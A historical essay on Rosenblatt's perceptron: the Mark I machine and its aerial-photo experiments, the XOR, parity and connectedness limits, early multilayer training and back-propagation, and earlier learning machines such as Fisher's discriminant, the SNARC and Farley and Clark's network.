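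Each circuit card held eight A-units, and an operator connected whole cards to the eight R-units through another plugboard. An experiment with two responses could give each one a source-set of 256 A-units. Pressing a button put the machine into its "respond" state, in which every R-unit's threshold started high and gradually fell. The R-unit with the largest input therefore turned on first, and it kept the others off if the operator had wired the R-units to inhibit one another.

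### Training by correction

To train the Mark I by error correction, the operator presented a pattern, pressed the button and watched the lights that showed the state of each R-unit. For each R-unit that gave a wrong answer, the operator moved a switch out of its middle position. This closed a feedback circuit from that R-unit to its A-units, and the motors of the active A-units turned in the direction that made the wrong answer less likely.

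Each R-unit locked itself on when it turned on, to prevent flickering, so the lights did not change by themselves when the correction had gone far enough. Every few seconds the operator had to return the machine to its "ready" state, which cleared the responses, and then make it respond again. Once an answer had changed, the operator moved that R-unit's switch back to the middle. The correction continued until the operator noticed the change, so an operator who checked rarely would overcorrect. In a simulation, by contrast, the program can add exactly 1 to each active value and then test the sum.

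The correction used the alpha rule, with the zeroing units off and reinforcement set to work in both directions. Forced learning was simpler because a timer ended the reinforcement, after between a fraction of a second and about a minute.

For long experiments the laboratory automated this second method. A slide projector shone the training patterns directly onto the photoresistors and changed the slide every 4 to 60 seconds. To label each pattern, the operators kept the top row of the retina free of patterns and drilled a small hole in the slide at one of ten places along that row. Light from the hole fell on a particular photoresistor, which set all the R-units to the right answer for that class. A tray held up to 80 labelled examples, and the machine could work through them unattended.

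### What the Mark I learned to recognize

The most detailed measurements come from a project to find out whether such a machine could help people search aerial photographs. Murray's *Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation* (1961) describes experiments he and Hay ran on the Mark I for the Navy. The long-term goal was a machine that could search large quantities of mostly uninteresting film for one kind of object.

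The experimenters first trained the machine to respond to the letter X, then tested it on X and nine other letters, ten times each, in any upright position. It responded to every X, but also to 53 of the 90 other letters (59%), including every E and every O. It was right 47 times out of 100, while a machine that never responded would have been right 90 times, so its perfect detection of X meant very little. The false alarms probably occurred because its training had used only X. Such training strengthens the A-units that an X activates but does little to weaken the response to other letters, so any letter that activates enough of the same units also triggers the response.

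Simple shapes gave better results. After training on an X-shaped cross, the machine responded to all 78 crosses and to 17% of the other patterns, which were circles, squares, triangles, hatched lines and scattered dots. After training on a circle, it responded to all 79 circles and to 29% of the other patterns, including 17 of 24 squares. This appears to fall well short of the 0.85 that Rosenblatt had predicted for new patterns in his standard example, squares and circles. However, he had assumed training on both shapes, and no one had trained this machine to reject squares.

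Murray tried to reduce the false alarms by projecting each pattern in four positions and combining the four responses. He also tried negative training, in which the experimenters showed the machine a few of the other patterns and trained it to keep its response off for them. The table gives the results for both targets.

| Target and training | Detected, one position | False alarms, one position | Detected, four positions | False alarms, four positions |
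|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross, target only | 12 of 12 | 27% | 6 of 6 | 3% |
| Cross, some negative training | 11 of 12 | 25% | 6 of 6 | 0% |
| Circle, target only | 12 of 12 | 47% | 4 of 6 | 33% |
| Circle, some negative training | 9 of 12 | 20% | 6 of 6 | 20% |

The samples are small, so one more hit or miss would change some of the figures considerably. Using four positions clearly helped with the cross. The circle remained difficult. With both remedies together, the remaining false alarms were on three of six squares and three of six triangles, the two shapes that had received no negative training.

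Negative training also made the machine worse at detecting patterns when two appeared at once, for example a cross together with a triangle. Using one position, the machine detected the cross in 93% of such pairs and the circle in 91% without negative training, but only 65% and 50% with it. Murray thought that several rounds of alternating positive and negative training, instead of the single round the experimenters had given, would have recovered most of the loss.

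The experimenters could not use actual aerial photographs because the retina had only 400 points and no greys, which turned even a good photograph into a meaningless scatter of black spots. Instead, they traced the outlines of objects from photographs, filled them in as solid silhouettes and projected these, sometimes with a pattern of lines or dots on top to represent clutter. They trained half of the Mark I to detect a ship. It detected the ship in 20 of 24 cluttered images and gave a false alarm for 3 of 24 images of clutter alone.

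In another test the target was an aircraft inside a revetment, a protective bank around a parking place. The machine responded to 11 of 12 of these, to none of the 12 empty revetments, and to only 2 of 12 aircraft without a revetment. This is perhaps the most encouraging result, since the target shared much of its outline with the patterns the machine had to reject. The experimenters had given it some negative training on empty revetments, but none on aircraft alone.

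Murray also wanted to know whether a perceptron could learn a regular arrangement rather than an outline. The experimenters trained the machine on a square grid of dots, like a field of storage tanks seen from above, shifting and rotating it between presentations. The machine then responded to the full grid in every test at the training size, in 90% of tests at four fifths of that size, and in 40% at three fifths. The response rate was lower for smaller sections of the grid, falling to 60% for the smallest, and a background of lines cut the rate for the full grid to 20%. Murray gave no false-alarm rate for this experiment, so it is hard to say how much the response depended on the regular spacing and how much on the general density of dots.

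Uhr and Vossler wrote in *A Pattern Recognition Program that Generates, Evaluates, and Adjusts its Own Operators* that random networks had shown "relatively poor identification ability", citing Rosenblatt's papers of 1958 and 1960. They made an exception for a version of the perceptron that Roberts had modified. They were proposing a rival method, but Murray's results with letters and squares give their judgement some support.

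Murray thought the lack of greys would be the easiest fault to fix. He expected more difficulty in separating an object from its background and in recognizing things with no fixed outline, such as rivers and roads. He wanted future machines to handle these problems with special mechanisms for detecting edges, threads and straight lines. The designer would then make some of the choices that Rosenblatt had left to a table of random numbers.

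## What one layer of learned weights cannot do

Rosenblatt himself was the first to state a limit of the perceptron, in his 1958 paper for psychologists. He wrote that a perceptron with both pictures and sounds as input could learn to obey the command "Name the object on the left", but he expected it to have great difficulty with "Name the object left of the square". The first command refers to a fixed part of the retina, so the A-units that respond to that part can supply the answer. The second depends on the relative position of two objects, which could be anywhere on the retina. Rosenblatt compared this weakness to the behaviour of brain-damaged patients studied by the neurologist Kurt Goldstein. He thought that handling relations would need a system "more advanced in principle than the perceptron".

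In *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt explained that a simple perceptron can learn a relation, such as "to the left of", only by training separately on every arrangement in which it holds. Suppose an object and a square can each occupy any place in a grid of ten rows and ten columns. The object is to the left of the square in 4,500 arrangements, and learning the relation for a new object would take another 4,500. Rosenblatt hoped that a later machine would look at one thing and then the other, and work out the relation from the shift of attention.

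Rosenblatt did not prove that a perceptron could not learn relations. However, four inequalities prove that a single layer of weights will always fail at a much smaller task.

### Exclusive-or

Exclusive-or, usually written XOR, is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose a threshold unit with weights a and b and threshold θ could compute it. The unit turns on when its weighted sum is at least θ, so the four possible inputs require

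0 < θ (both inputs off, unit off),
a ≥ θ (only the first input on, unit on),
b ≥ θ (only the second input on, unit on),
a + b < θ (both inputs on, unit off).

Adding the second and third conditions gives a + b ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, a + b is greater than θ, which contradicts the fourth. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so no learning rule can find any.

A drawing shows the same result. The four possible input pairs are the corners of a square, with the first input running across and the second running up. A threshold unit divides the square with a straight line and turns on for points on one side. Two classes are linearly separable if a line, or a flat surface when there are more inputs, can put them on opposite sides. A line can separate the one corner where AND is true from the other three. But the two corners where XOR is true are diagonally opposite, and any line that has both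 on one side also has at least one of the other corners on that side, so XOR is not linearly separable.

Of the 16 logical functions of two inputs, only XOR and its opposite are not linearly separable. With more inputs, the separable functions quickly become rare.

| Inputs | Logical functions | Linearly separable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 14 |
| 3 | 256 | 104 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 1,882 |
| 5 | about 4.3 billion | 94,572 |

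Researchers knew early about the limits of single-layer networks. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, quotes a 1961 review by J. K. Hawkins that used XOR as its example and called these limits "extremely severe".

### One more A-unit

Rosenblatt's perceptron had a layer of A-units between the retina and the response, and with suitable A-units it can compute XOR. For example, one A-unit could repeat the first input, another could repeat the second, and a third could compute AND. If their values are 1, 1 and −2 and the R-unit has a threshold of 0.5, the R-unit responds only when exactly one input is on.

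| Inputs | A-units on | Signal to the R-unit | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | none | 0 | off |
| 1, 0 | first | 1 | on |
| 0, 1 | second | 1 | on |
| 1, 1 | all three | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | off |

The error-correction rule can learn exclusive or if a fixed AND unit is added, because only the last layer has to learn. Without the AND unit, and with the examples in the order 00, 01, 10, 11, the rule makes four corrections, returns to weights of zero and repeats the cycle forever. With the AND unit, and a constant input in place of the threshold, it makes 29 corrections and stops in the twelfth pass. The final weights are 2 on each of the two inputs, −5 on the AND unit and −1 on the constant input.

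The claim that perceptrons cannot do XOR therefore holds for a threshold unit connected directly to its inputs, but not for Rosenblatt's full design. Part of the confusion comes from how people now use the word "perceptron". The review article *Deep Learning Applied to Computational Mechanics* (2023) notes that later writers have described Rosenblatt's network of 1,000 neurons as a single neuron.

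Rosenblatt proved that a large enough perceptron can represent every possible classification of its input patterns. His construction gives each possible pattern its own A-unit, with an excitatory connection from every lit point, an inhibitory one from every dark point, and a threshold equal to the number of excitatory connections. The unit responds only to that pattern, so its value can be +1 or −1 according to the pattern's class. A retina of 400 points would need about 10¹²⁰ A-units, and Rosenblatt conceded that the construction was "clearly uneconomical".

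Rosenblatt pointed out that a perceptron could in principle learn to give the same outputs as a digital computer, but only if its training included every program and every set of data, which would leave nothing to generalize to. To add a million digits in one step, a perceptron would need to represent every possible sequence of a million digits. A machine that adds one digit at a time needs only about 10⁸ states, one for each combination of running total and next digit.

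### Parity and connectedness

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied what a perceptron can do when each A-unit is connected to only part of the retina. They thought parallel computation was interesting only if it combined many simple, local pieces of evidence. They therefore defined a perceptron's "order" as the largest number of retinal points connected to any one A-unit, and asked how the order needed for a task changes as the retina grows.

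Parity extends XOR to any number of points, and the answer is "on" if an odd number of them are lit. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one A-unit covers the whole retina. Their proof uses polynomials, but a shorter one exists.

A perceptron can compute parity, meaning whether the number of lit points is odd or even, only if at least one A-unit covers the whole retina. Suppose none does. For any A-unit, choose a point it does not cover, and pair each pattern with the one that differs only at that point. One pattern in each pair is odd and the other even, and the A-unit responds to both or to neither. Over all possible patterns, it is therefore on for equally many odd and even ones, so whatever its value, it adds the same total to the signals for both kinds. Since this is true of every A-unit, the signals for all the odd patterns have the same total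 as the signals for all the even ones. But if the perceptron computed parity, every odd pattern would send a larger signal than every even one, and the totals would differ.

This argument is a special case of a result that Rosenblatt had proved in 1961. He defined an A-unit's "bias ratio" as the number of patterns in one class that activate it, divided by the number in the other class that do. He showed that no solution exists if all the responding A-units have the same ratio, and here every ratio is 1.

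The theorem restricts what the A-units cover, but it does not imply that every kind of perceptron needs an enormous number of them. On a 400-point retina, 400 A-units are enough if each has an excitatory connection from every point. The first has a threshold of 1, the second a threshold of 2, and so on, and their values alternate between +1 and −1. If five points are lit, the first five units turn on and the signal is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. If six are lit, it is 0. But these units count points across the whole image, so they don't rely on local evidence.

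Random wiring makes the problem worse. The same proof shows that to compute the parity of any particular group of points, some A-unit must be connected to every point in the group. Suppose each A-unit is connected to ten different points chosen at random from 400. The table shows how many units a designer would have to draw, on average, to get one connected to the whole group.

| Points in the group | Random A-units per useful one |
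|---|---|
| 2 | about 1,800 |
| 3 | about 88,000 |
| 4 | about 5 million |
| 5 | about 330 million |
| 10 | about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ |

Even a unit with the right connections needs a suitable threshold. Minsky had argued more generally in 1961, in a passage that Olazaran quotes, that random methods have little chance of finding enough useful properties for patterns that are at all abstract. Many random units have a slight bias towards one class when the task is to tell squares from circles, but they have none when the task is parity.

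The other famous case is connectedness, which means that all the lit points belong to one unbroken figure. One example has three long horizontal lines, one above another. At the left end, a short stroke joins the middle line to either the top or the bottom line, and another stroke does the same at the right end. If both strokes go up, the bottom line is unattached, and if both go down, the top line is. If one goes up and the other down, all three lines are joined. The figure is connected exactly when the strokes point in different directions, which is XOR.

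Now suppose each A-unit covers a small patch, so that none reaches both ends. The signal is then the sum of a part that depends on the left stroke, a part that depends on the right stroke, and a constant. The signals for the two connected figures add up to the same total as those for the two unconnected ones, so the four inequalities again have no solution. For A-units whose connections can be scattered, Minsky and Papert proved that the required order grows without limit as the retina grows. On a retina of 100 by 100 points, they wrote, some units would have to cover "many hundreds of points".

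An ordinary program can easily decide whether a figure is connected. It finds a black square, marks it and its black neighbours, then marks their black neighbours, and continues until it finds no new ones. It then erases the marked squares, and if any black squares remain, the figure was not connected. Minsky and Papert emphasized this contrast with the perceptron.

Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that people are bad at judging parity and connectedness too, so a model of human perception should also fail at them. Nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, and the two mazes on the cover of *Perceptrons* are also hard to tell apart at a glance. I find this argument persuasive for parity but less so for connectedness, because people easily see where one simple object ends and another begins. Olazaran points out that Rosenblatt himself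 listed the separation of a figure from its background among the "most baffling impediments" to his theory.

### Training the earlier layers

A suitable first layer exists for each of these tasks, so the more important question was how a network could learn one. When an R-unit is wrong, the experimenter knows which answer it should have given but not what each A-unit should have done, because many combinations of A-units could produce the right response.

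Rosenblatt gave a simple example of how correction can fail when the experimenter knows only that the joint answer is wrong. Two R-units are both on, but only the first should be. If the experimenter corrects both, both turn off. That is also wrong, so the next correction turns both on again, and the machine can alternate forever.

Rosenblatt also proved that no deterministic rule using only local information can always train the connections into the A-units. If two A-units start with identical connections and values, they respond identically and receive identical corrections, so the rule can't solve a task that requires them to differ. He concluded that the training procedure must include randomness.

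Rosenblatt's "back-propagating error correction procedure" of 1961 uses the errors of the R-units to assign errors to the A-units. If an active A-unit contributes to an R-unit's error, the procedure marks it, with probability p₁, to be turned off. If an inactive A-unit would have helped, the procedure marks it, with probability p₂, to be turned on. With a smaller probability, p₃, it also marks inactive A-units that would not have helped to be turned on, in case they are useful for another pattern. It then corrects the incoming connections of each marked A-unit as if that unit were an R-unit.

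Carl Kesler simulated this on telling horizontal bars from vertical ones. With only 20 A-units for 40 patterns, many of the perceptrons probably could not solve the task unless their first layer changed. Perceptrons with 50 connections to each A-unit began with worse wiring than those with four, but overtook them when the probabilities of changing the first layer were 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1. Large probabilities could make learning worse, because the first layer kept changing while the last layer was still adjusting to it. Rosenblatt therefore changed the first layer only when a correction to the last one had failed.

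The proof was weaker than the one for a single layer. It showed that the network would keep returning by chance to first-layer weights that allowed a solution, and would eventually keep such weights long enough for the last layer to find it. Rosenblatt completed this argument only for weights that could not grow beyond a fixed limit, and wrote that the general case "still remains to be rigorously proven". The completed part gave no useful estimate of how long learning would take.

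Adding fixed layers did not make up for having only one learned layer. R. D. Joseph calculated the effect of inserting more and more layers of random inhibitory units, tuned so that activity neither dies out nor spreads to every unit. Eventually each pattern activates a statistically independent set of units, and all tasks become equally hard. With 100 units in the last layer, accuracy on the 40 bars is about 0.92, however they are divided into classes. This is better than the 0.80 Rosenblatt calculated for separating even-numbered from odd-numbered bars, but worse than the 0.96 he calculated for separating horizontal from vertical bars.

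Rosenblatt's other attempt used no labels. In a network with two layers of A-units, a connection between the layers grew stronger if its first-layer unit was active at one moment and its second-layer unit at the next. Patterns that often followed one another would come to activate the same second-layer units. He reasoned that an observer usually sees the same object for a while as it moves, so patterns close in time tend to be views of one object. In his analysis, even two arbitrary sets of random-dot patterns could form separate classes if each pattern was nearly always followed by another from its own set. With ten patterns in each set, the probability of this had to be above about 91% for the full effect.

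Rosenblatt (1963), in *Collected Technical Papers, Volume 2*, acknowledged that several critics thought the network would never settle, because a random series would sooner or later include a run of patterns long enough to disrupt it. He asked the mathematician Harry Kesten for help, and Kesten proved that at any chosen time the network is very probably close to its predicted state, provided the steps between patterns are short enough. The proof does not rule out an eventual disruption. Kesten also had to replace the sudden threshold with a response that rises gradually, a change that later proved essential to training many layers, for a different reason.

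Other researchers also lacked a general rule for training more than one layer. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had a procedure for two layers that altered whichever first-layer units needed the least change, and reported that it worked well in small experiments. Widrow told Olazaran that the group tried repeatedly to find a general rule, but it never did. At the Stanford Research Institute, Nils Nilsson wrote in 1965 that no efficient rule for training all the layers existed.

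### Whether the 1969 book stopped the research

Some groups had already left neural networks before *Perceptrons* was published, which does not fit well with the common account that the book stopped research on them until the 1980s. According to Olazaran, who interviewed many of the participants in 1989, Widrow's group had moved to adaptive filters and antennas by the mid-1960s. At about the same time, the Stanford Research Institute group was running out of money for its learning machine and turned to Shakey, a mobile robot controlled by symbolic programs. Both groups said the failure to train several layers was an important reason for the change.

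Memories may be unreliable after more than twenty years. Widrow, for example, recalled that his colleague Marcian Hoff left for Intel in 1965 or 1966, but Intel did not exist until 1968. Nilsson's 1965 book and Widrow's 1967 paper on antennas still support the general order of events.

Minsky and Papert replied in the expanded edition of 1988 that progress had stalled before their book appeared. They said researchers had found no better way than Rosenblatt's to assign credit and blame inside a network, and perceptrons could not represent the knowledge that many problems required. They were broadly right about the timing, but Minsky's criticism began before the book. He had argued with Rosenblatt in public since the late 1950s. He also advised the Stanford Research Institute group a couple of times, and the group hired one of his students to teach it the programming language used in symbolic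 research.

In the book, Minsky and Papert also went beyond their theorems, giving an "intuitive judgement that the extension [to many layers] is sterile", though they called confirming or rejecting this an important research problem. In a 1971 report to funding agencies, they wrote that almost nothing was known about networks whose first layer consists of threshold units that each take input from the whole image, but that they believed such networks could do little more than low-order perceptrons. The network of 400 counting units above is of this kind, and it computes parity, which no low-order perceptron can do.

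Olazaran describes the book as the final push in a dispute that was already going against the perceptron. In a later article, he argues that the official version, in which the book had shown that the whole approach must be abandoned, arose from the success of symbolic artificial intelligence and its control over resources. He adds that researchers rewrote this history after neural networks revived. He approaches science as a contest of rhetoric, and I think this makes him too ready to treat the results as negotiable. The theorems were correct, though opinions could differ about how much they mattered for larger networks. On that question, the book probably did more to discourage newcomers than to drive out earlier researchers, who had already left.

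### Back-propagation

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized a rule that trains every layer of a network. Others had worked out the mathematics earlier, including Seppo Linnainmaa in 1970 and Paul Werbos, who applied it to learning systems in his 1974 thesis. The rule requires units whose output rises smoothly with their weighted sum. If the output instead jumps at a threshold, a small change in a weight usually doesn't affect it, and so doesn't show which direction of change would help.

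Take a network with one layer of intermediate units, the counterpart of A-units, and one output unit. Each unit turns its weighted sum z into 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), a number between 0 and 1. Let o be the output, y the right answer, hⱼ the output of intermediate unit j, and vⱼ its weight to the output unit. The blame for the output unit, δ, and for each intermediate unit, δⱼ, are

δ = (y − o) · o(1 − o),
δⱼ = δ · vⱼ · hⱼ(1 − hⱼ).

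The factors o(1 − o) and hⱼ(1 − hⱼ) are the slopes of the smooth curve. Each weight into an intermediate unit then changes by the product of a small constant, δⱼ, and the input on that connection.

Suppose the right answer is 1 and the output is 0.6, so δ is 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.096. If an intermediate unit has an output of 0.5 and a weight of 2, its blame is 0.096 × 2 × 0.25 = 0.048. Because the blame is positive, a stronger output from this unit would move the final output closer to 1, so the rule raises the weights on the unit's active inputs. If its weight were −2, the blame would be −0.048 and the rule would lower them.

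Rosenblatt's procedure mostly moved units in the same directions as back-propagation does, but chance decided whether a unit changed, and each change was a whole step. Back-propagation calculates how much each weight contributes to the error, so it can adjust all the weights at once, in proportion to their contributions. It still needs unequal starting weights, for the reason Rosenblatt had proved, so designers set them randomly.

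With backpropagation, small networks learned XOR and parity, including the weights in their first layers. Rumelhart and his colleagues concluded that Minsky and Papert's pessimism about multilayer learning "was misplaced". However, backpropagation has no equivalent of the perceptron convergence theorem, because training can settle on weights that are better than any nearby weights but still give wrong answers. The rule revived the field without being as dependable as the single-layer rules, which Widrow and his contemporaries had wanted to match. In 1988 Minsky and Papert predicted that such training would fail on large problems, but it has since succeeded in networks with billions of weights.

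Today's networks share the perceptron's basic arrangement of layers of simple units that add up weighted inputs. The weights initially contain no information about the task and change in response to errors on examples. The last layer still does roughly what an R-unit did, weighing features that earlier units have detected. Most other parts of the design have different origins. Back-propagation extends Widrow and Hoff's rule rather than Rosenblatt's, and networks now learn the early connections that Rosenblatt normally set at random. Many units output their weighted sum when it is positive and zero otherwise, a response that *Deep Learning Applied to Computational Mechanics* traces to experiments on nerve fibres in the 1950s.

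## Earlier learning machines and the sense in which the perceptron was first

Teaching material on neural networks usually presents the perceptron as the first model that learned its weights from examples. The course page *The Perceptron* calls it the first artificial neuron that could learn from data, unlike the McCulloch-Pitts neuron, whose weights were fixed. Notes titled *Perceptron* call it the first model for supervised learning, which means learning from labelled examples. Another set of notes, also titled *Perceptron*, makes the narrower claim that it was the first learning algorithm with a rigorous guarantee of convergence.

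These are different claims, and an earlier system could be a counterexample to one but not the others. Together they involve six conditions: adjustable weights, labelled examples, a network of neuron-like units, a working run, a proof that the method succeeds, and correct answers for patterns outside the training set.

### Weights calculated from data

Statisticians had been fitting weights to data for more than a century. The French mathematician Adrien-Marie Legendre published the method of least squares in 1805 as a way to calculate the orbits of comets. It chooses the weights that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the weighted sums and the known answers.

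For the four OR examples, the weights can be calculated directly from averages. The average label is 1 when the first input is on and 0 when it is off, so the first weight is 1, and the second is 1 for the same reason. A constant of −0.5 then makes the average sum equal the average label. The four sums are −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, all with the right sign. Widrow and Hoff's rule approaches these weights over many small steps. Averaging works here because every combination of inputs appears exactly once. In general, finding the weights requires solving simultaneous equations, one for each weight.

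In 1936 the British statistician Ronald Fisher used weighted sums to classify. He had four measurements, in centimetres, from 50 plants of each of several iris species, and he wanted the weighted sum that best separated two species. His criterion was the gap between the species' average scores relative to the spread of scores within each species. For *Iris setosa* and *Iris versicolor* he obtained

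sepal length + 5.90 × sepal width − 7.13 × petal length − 10.10 × petal width.

The average *setosa* plant scores about 12.3 and the average *versicolor* about −21.5, so a new plant can be assigned to a species by whether its score is above or below the halfway point, about −4.6. This is a threshold unit whose weights come from 100 labelled examples. Fisher also showed that least squares gives the same weights, apart from their overall scale, when it is fitted to numbers that stand for the two species. The slides titled *Lecture Notes* therefore place Fisher at the start of a mathematical lineage leading to Widrow and Hoff.

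Fisher's method came at least two decades before the perceptron, so the perceptron was not the first model for supervised learning. Fisher had no network and no theory of the brain, and his method needs all the data at once. This requirement mattered in practice for a large perceptron. Fitting 512 weights by least squares requires a table of how every pair of inputs varies together, which has more than 131,000 different entries. The largest IBM 704 could hold 32,768 numbers in its main memory. The perceptron's error-correction rule needs only the 512 weights and the current example.

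### Networks and machines trained by reward

Alan Turing described trainable networks in *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report. He considered what he called unorganised machines, made of identical simple units connected at random. In one kind, every connection had a switch, and a trainer could shape the network by sending signals that set each switch to pass or block impulses. The connections had only these two settings, and Turing never ran such a network, though he hoped to try it once electronic computers were available.

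Turing did train a different kind of machine, working it by hand on paper. Its table of actions was mostly blank. When it reached a blank, it chose an action at random and entered it provisionally. A "pain" signal erased all the provisional entries, and a "pleasure" signal made them permanent. Turing turned this into a universal machine, one that can carry out any computation, though he admitted that his method was not much like teaching a child. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Interesting Stuff for Download*, dates the report's publication to 1970. In his history of the field, Rosenblatt mentions Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers but not this report.

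Two British machines of the same period changed themselves without a network like Turing's, but neither sorted patterns into classes. W. Ross Ashby's homeostat, also of 1948, had four units that acted on one another electrically. Whenever a unit's reading went out of range, a stepping switch gave its inputs new random strengths, and this repeated until all four readings stayed in range. Rosenblatt's coin-tossing version of error correction also makes random changes until no errors remain. W. Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist, built a circuit that learned to respond to a whistle as it did to a light after the two had repeatedly been paired.

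Marvin Minsky came much closer. In 1951, while he was a graduate student, he and Dean Edmonds built the SNARC, a network of about 40 electronic neurons. MIT's *Selected Publications of Marvin Minsky* lists it as the first connectionist learning machine. Each connection passed a signal with a certain probability and kept a brief record of whether it had just done so. When the operator gave a reward, a motor turned a control knob on every connection that had recently passed a signal, making that connection more likely to pass signals in the future. By Minsky's later account, the positions of forty such knobs were the machine's memory. The Mark I stored its values in much the same way eight years later.

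The SNARC was a working machine with neuron-like units and adjustable weights, but it learned from rewards rather than labelled examples. A reward indicates that something in the recent activity was good, without identifying the right answer to a particular pattern. Minsky used the machine to imitate a rat learning a maze, and he published no counts of its successes to compare with a learning curve. Minsky (1954) developed the theory further in his doctoral thesis, *Theory of Neural-Analog Reinforcement Systems*. He later told Web of Stories that most of it dealt with how neurons could perform logical reasoning, with some shorter, more speculative chapters on networks that predict what comes next in several streams of data.

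### Farley and Clark's network

Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark, at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, have the best claim to have preceded Rosenblatt. They simulated a learning network on a digital computer in 1954 and extended the work in *Generalization of Pattern Recognition in a Self-Organizing System* (Clark and Farley, 1955).

Clark and Farley's network had 16 threshold elements, eight for input and eight for output. Any element connected to any other with a probability of 0.75. Each connection had a "weight", a whole number from 0 to 15, and they used the word as it is used today, for a value belonging to a connection. An element fired when its accumulated excitation exceeded its threshold, and then could not fire again for a short time. The program divided the output elements into two groups of four and took the difference between the numbers firing in each group as the network's output.

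Clark and Farley trained their network to move its output in one direction when shown the pattern 11110000 and in the opposite direction when shown 00001111. At every time step, the program checked whether the output had just moved the right way. If it had, the program added 1 to every weight that had just helped to fire an element, and if it had moved the wrong way, the program subtracted 1 from each. Because the program checked only the output for errors, some weights changed in the wrong direction. Clark and Farley relied on these errors averaging out over many steps, which they called "statistical cooperation". They also added random noise, since the network could otherwise get stuck in a short repeating cycle. Training took about five minutes.

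Willis Ware, who chaired the conference session, described the network as being rewarded for correct responses. But the rule needed a label for each pattern to determine which direction was right. In this respect it is closer to supervised training than to the SNARC.

The 1955 paper has two experiments. In the first, the program flipped each digit of the training patterns at random, with a probability of up to 0.25. Most networks still learned, though one or two of the half-dozen or so failed, which Clark and Farley put down to unlucky wiring. In the second experiment they trained networks on the two clean patterns, froze the weights, and then presented all 256 possible patterns of eight digits. They expected a network to assign each pattern to the half that had more 1s in it. There are 186 patterns with more 1s in one half than in the other. Clark and Farley's published counts give these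 results for them:

| Network | Expected class | Opposite class | Output too weak to classify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical network before training | 47 | 58 | 81 |
| First trained network | 96 | 16 | 74 |
| Second trained network | 78 | 19 | 89 |
| Third trained network, with extra noise | 96 | 27 | 63 |

After seeing only two patterns, the first trained network was right 86% of the time when it gave a definite answer, compared with 45% for the untrained network. A majority vote among the three trained networks reduced the wrong answers to about eight, although all three disagreed on 31 of the 256 patterns. The large number of weak outputs is a limitation. Clark and Farley expected bigger networks to do better, because one half of a larger pattern can outnumber the other by more than four.

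They compared this with rats, which learn to tell a horizontal bar from a vertical one and can then tell horizontal rows of dots from vertical ones without more training. They argued that their network should be able to do the same if something first centred each figure on the same input elements, since most of the dots would fall inside the area of the matching bar. Rosenblatt's perceptron also generalizes by overlap, and it has the same difficulty when a shape moves to another part of the retina.

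Clark and Farley had no equivalent of Rosenblatt's formulas, so they could not predict how well a network of a given size and wiring would do. They also had no proof that training would succeed, and sometimes it failed. Walter Pitts, who commented on the paper at the conference, urged them to stop connecting all the elements with equal probability and to use more interesting distributions. He also suggested training many random networks and looking for what the changes had in common. Rosenblatt's theory partly answered that kind of question, because it concerns what a whole class of randomly wired networks will typically do.

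### Cell assemblies, counting machines and checkers

Rochester, Holland and colleagues (1956), in *Tests on a cell assembly theory of the action of the brain*, simulated Hebb's theory on an IBM 704, the type of computer Rosenblatt began using a year later. Connections strengthened when the neurons they joined were active together, with no labels or reward. Groups of neurons organized themselves into assemblies, though the researchers acknowledged that these did not yet behave as the theory required. They also reported a plausible mechanism for short-term memory. They were testing whether assemblies would form, not training the network to give particular answers, so the experiment has little bearing on supervised learning.

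Albert Uttley's conditional probability machines had a unit for every combination of input signs and learned by counting how often each combination occurred. In the umbrella record, cloud and wind appeared together on two mornings and it rained on one of them, so such a machine estimates the probability of rain given both signs as a half. A falling barometer appeared on three mornings, all wet, which gives a probability of 1. The machine signals rain when the probability is above a chosen level. It would therefore predict rain on a morning with a falling barometer but no cloud or wind, a combination missing from the record. The learned umbrella weights gave the same answer.

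Uttley's machine learns from labelled examples by counting the label as one more input. He built small working models, but the machine's size grows quickly with the number of signs, since three signs have seven combinations and twenty have more than a million. Training updates its counts rather than pushing weights up or down until the answer is right.

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a checkers program that adjusted its own weights. It scored a position by multiplying features, such as the number of pieces each side could move, by their weights and adding up the results. To learn, it compared the score it gave a position directly with the score it obtained by looking several moves ahead, rather than with a correct score supplied by a person. If looking ahead gave a higher score, the features favouring the program in that position had probably counted for too little. The program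 tracked how well each feature agreed with these differences and reset the weights accordingly. It used 16 features at a time from a list of 38 and replaced those that proved least useful.

Samuel reported that in eight or ten hours of machine time, his checkers program could learn to play better than he could. The program had some form of learning by 1955, but he published the full account of its adjustable coefficients in 1959, so it is less clear that the coefficients came before the perceptron. According to Brooks, the 1959 paper introduced the term "machine learning". The program had no network, and a person chose all 38 features, but it met a much harder test than squares and circles because its coefficients had to work in positions it had never seen.

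### What Rosenblatt claimed

Rosenblatt did not claim in 1958 to have built the first system that learned weights from examples, but he made several narrower claims of priority in his magazine article. He considered the perceptron the first system proved to work with such a simple memory mechanism, in which a unit merely gains strength from being active. He also called it the first that could solve non-trivial problems with fewer units than the human nervous system. He wrote that no earlier system had spontaneously organized its environment in a way related to the human idea of similarity.

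The claim about economy is reasonable for perceiving patterns, since the number of combinations in Uttley's scheme grows so quickly, but "fewer units than the human nervous system" allows about ten billion. Farley and Clark's sixteen elements were far more economical than any perceptron, though their problem was nearly trivial. Whether the claim about simple memory holds depends on what counts as proof, because Farley and Clark had a simple rule that worked in simulations and Rosenblatt had a theory that explained why his should work. His claim about spontaneous organization was the weakest of the three because it rested on his new theorem about decaying values, which he had not yet tested. Rosenblatt conceded that others had already proposed statistical schemes for sorting patterns, but he argued that those would need a logical program to run them, whereas the perceptron sorted patterns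 because of how it was organized.

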